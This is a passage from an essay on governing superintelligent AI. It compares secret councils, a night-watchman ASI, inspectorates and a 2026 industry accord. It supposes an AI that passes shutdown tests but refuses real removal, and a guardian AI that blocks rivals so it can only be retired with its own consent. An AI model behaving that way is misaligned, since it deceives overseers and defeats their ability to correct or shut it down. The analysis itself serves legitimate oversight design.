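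### A public body with secret work

A council could be public and still keep secrets, under a public law that states when secrecy is allowed. The United States has had a body like this, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, since 1978. The Chief Justice appoints eleven federal judges to it for up to seven years, and they decide in secret whether the government may spy on particular targets.

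In 2006 this court approved the collection of nearly all Americans' phone records, under a secret reading of a public law that most people thought was much narrower. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the reading, warned in 2011 that people would be angry when they found out, but he could not tell them what he meant. They found out in 2013 because Edward Snowden leaked a court order.

A public mandate can grow in secret, and eleven respectable judges did not prevent it. But once people found out, they knew which law to change. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection, allowed outside lawyers to argue against the government before the court, and required the government to publish the court's important rulings where it could. A stewardship council that used this model should have such lawyers from the start. It would also have to accept that bribers, kidnappers and foreign spies would know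 the stewards' names.

### A guardian AI with a short list of duties

Limiting what the AI can do would reduce the power that might need to be recalled. Eric Neyman, an alignment researcher, proposed a limited artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). The name comes from the night-watchman state, a government that protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Neyman's AI would play a similar role between countries. It would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leave murders to the police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the attack would fail and, if that didn't work, destroy the weapons without hurting anyone.

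Nothing about the AI would be secret. The leading powers, probably including the United States and China, would negotiate its duties in advance and check that its builders had trained it to follow those duties and had not hidden any other loyalty in it. A separate process, perhaps a panel of people, would settle unclear cases. The major powers could change its duties or retire it by consensus. Neyman assumes that engineers have largely solved the problem of making an AI trustworthy, and that assumption removes many of the doubts about guardians.

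The narrow mandate is the best part of Neyman's proposal, but it already covers more than keeping the peace. The AI would also block premature claims to other parts of the galaxy, stop countries from using underhanded tactics in negotiations, and prevent other AIs from becoming strong enough to threaten it. Deciding which negotiating tactics are underhanded takes the kind of moral judgement that Dahl doubted guardians had. And since nobody may build a rival, people could retire the AI only if it cooperated.

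Requiring consensus makes it even harder to retire a faulty AI. If six major powers each independently have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to retire it, all six will agree only 26 per cent of the time. One reader pointed out that the terms of any negotiated exit would depend on what happens if countries fail to agree. Today the last resort is war, which the AI would have abolished. A country that did well under the arrangement could therefore refuse to end it with little to fear. Governments, not the public, would hold the power to retire the AI, and many people live under governments they can't dismiss.

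### Several keys

Neyman also considers dividing the work among several AIs. America and China might each build a night watchman to oversee the other's side of the world, or one AI might propose actions, another check that they fall within the mandate, and a third carry them out. Separate councils could divide the stewards' power in the same way. If each had its own engineers, sources and AI, capturing one council would not be enough to take control. This protects less if the AIs share a developer or training data, because they may then share a fault. Night watchmen built to prevent war could also start one if they disagreed about Taiwan.

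The number of bodies that can stop the AI should be chosen carefully. Bostrom points out that when several people can each take a step alone, even a very unwise step becomes likely. Suppose five bodies can vote to suspend the AI. Each has a 2 per cent chance in any year of voting for suspension without good reason, and each notices a real abuse 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

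| Votes needed to suspend the AI | Chance of a wrongful suspension in a year | Chance that a real abuse goes unstopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 3 | Under 0.01% | 16% |
| 5 | Practically none | 83% |

With these invented figures, requiring two votes looks like a good compromise. Unanimity, the rule closest to Neyman's consensus, is by far the worst at stopping abuse. A proposer who believes that a day without the AI would kill millions might still choose three votes. The last column is far too optimistic if all five bodies depend on the guardian AI for their information.

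### International inspectors

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested a different outside check in *Governance of superintelligence*. They called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how developers used their systems. They also wanted people around the world to set the limits for AI democratically, but admitted that they did not know how to design a process for this.

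António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that the world would instead get a patchwork of overlapping institutions, and so far it has been right. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular global dialogue on AI, but neither can inspect a laboratory.

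The IAEA is a limited model. Quartz notes that North Korea joined in 1974 and left in 1994. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Quartz also notes that in 2019 the agency's head said it was struggling to keep up with inspections. When the IAEA finds a violation, it reports to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response. Still, IAEA inspectors do not work for the people they inspect, and every secret council lacks that independence.

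### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In 2026 the AI companies promised something more modest. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. These evaluators could watch a model during training and talk to the engineers, instead of testing whatever version the company handed over. Neither pledge is a law, and either company could withdraw its own.

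On 29 September President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Brockman, who had helped propose an international inspectorate three years earlier, signed for OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other computer systems;
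- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Each company works with its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. The auditor assesses the company's controls and reports to the company's board committee. None of the four layers requires reporting to a regulator or the public. An auditor who found that a company had lost control of a model would therefore tell that company's directors, who might act on it or might decide to wait until after the product launch.

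Nothing in the accord is legally binding. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The accord's text does acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that a new federal task force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the beginning of February 2027.

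The companies have at least accepted some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports a White House statement of 3 December, after the task force met the signatories. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by that date too.

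These arrangements are an improvement on a company that only checks itself, and reporters will be able to ask in January who the auditors are. But they provide no way to recall anyone's power. The auditor can inform the board, which can then choose whether to stop the company. The equivalent for the stewards would be an auditor they hired who reported to three of them.

### The two councils compared

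Suppose a proposer took the objections seriously and combined the better parts of these designs. A published treaty creates the redesigned council and lists the only dangers its guardian AI may act on: engineered plagues, invasions, and uninspected rival superintelligences. The member countries' parliaments appoint seven publicly named stewards for single six-year terms and can dismiss them. The stewards can veto the AI's actions but cannot give it orders. An inspectorate with its own budget, sources and AI systems reports to the parliaments. Every two years, a panel of a thousand citizens decides which losses are worth accepting for which reductions in risk. The AI's authority lapses every six months unless most of the parliaments renew it. Its weights, its current investigations and the location of its computers stay secret.

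| Test | Reference council | Redesigned council |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Fails. Nobody outside knows that it exists, so nobody could have agreed to it. | Mostly passes. Voters can debate the treaty and elect parliaments that will end it, but people in other countries have no say. |
| Selection | Fails. Any four stewards choose every new member. | Passes, with some risk. Outsiders appoint the stewards, and people who know a candidate can object, but a public office attracts power-seekers. |
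| Competence | Fails. The stewards rely on one AI, and nobody else can test how well they judge it. | Unproven. Inspectors can test the stewards with planted errors, but only of kinds they can think of. |
| Capture | Fails. The AI, its developer or a briber needs only four people, and no outsider would notice. | Partly passes. Someone would have to mislead the inspectors as well, which is easier if both sets of AI systems share a flaw. |
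| Removal | Fails. Only the stewards can dismiss a steward, and a bad majority can keep its seats. | Passes for the stewards. For the AI it depends on whether the AI stops when its authority lapses. |

The redesigned council would sometimes do worse in a crisis. In the epidemic example, four members of the reference council could close a border the same afternoon. The treaty would let the AI warn every health ministry and trace an engineered virus to the laboratory that made it, but not close a border. A minister would have to do that openly. If she took nine days and cases doubled every three, there would be eight times as many cases by the time the border closed. In return, the seasonal worker would know whom to sue for her wages, and the ferry captain could suggest testing passengers instead. The treaty could shorten the delay by letting the AI recommend a closure that starts at once and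 ends after two weeks unless a parliament extends it.

The redesigned council is an unusually well-equipped public agency and no longer a council of guardians, as a proposer might complain. Anyone who prefers the reference council has to say which of the lost powers was worth having. Some answers would be respectable. For example, someone convinced that a black ball is coming, that parliaments will not act in time and that the stewards are good could accept all five failures in the middle column for the sake of survival, though nobody outside the council could check those three judgements.

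The redesigned council's weakest point is whether the AI would stop when its authority lapsed, and engineers could test this before anyone depended on it. The parliaments could deliberately let the authority lapse in a quiet week while inspectors watched whether the AI stopped. They would have to repeat the test after every major upgrade. Even a long record of successful tests would leave some doubt about whether the treaty could be enforced, because an AI that wanted to keep its power might stop in every test and then refuse when the parliaments really meant to remove it.
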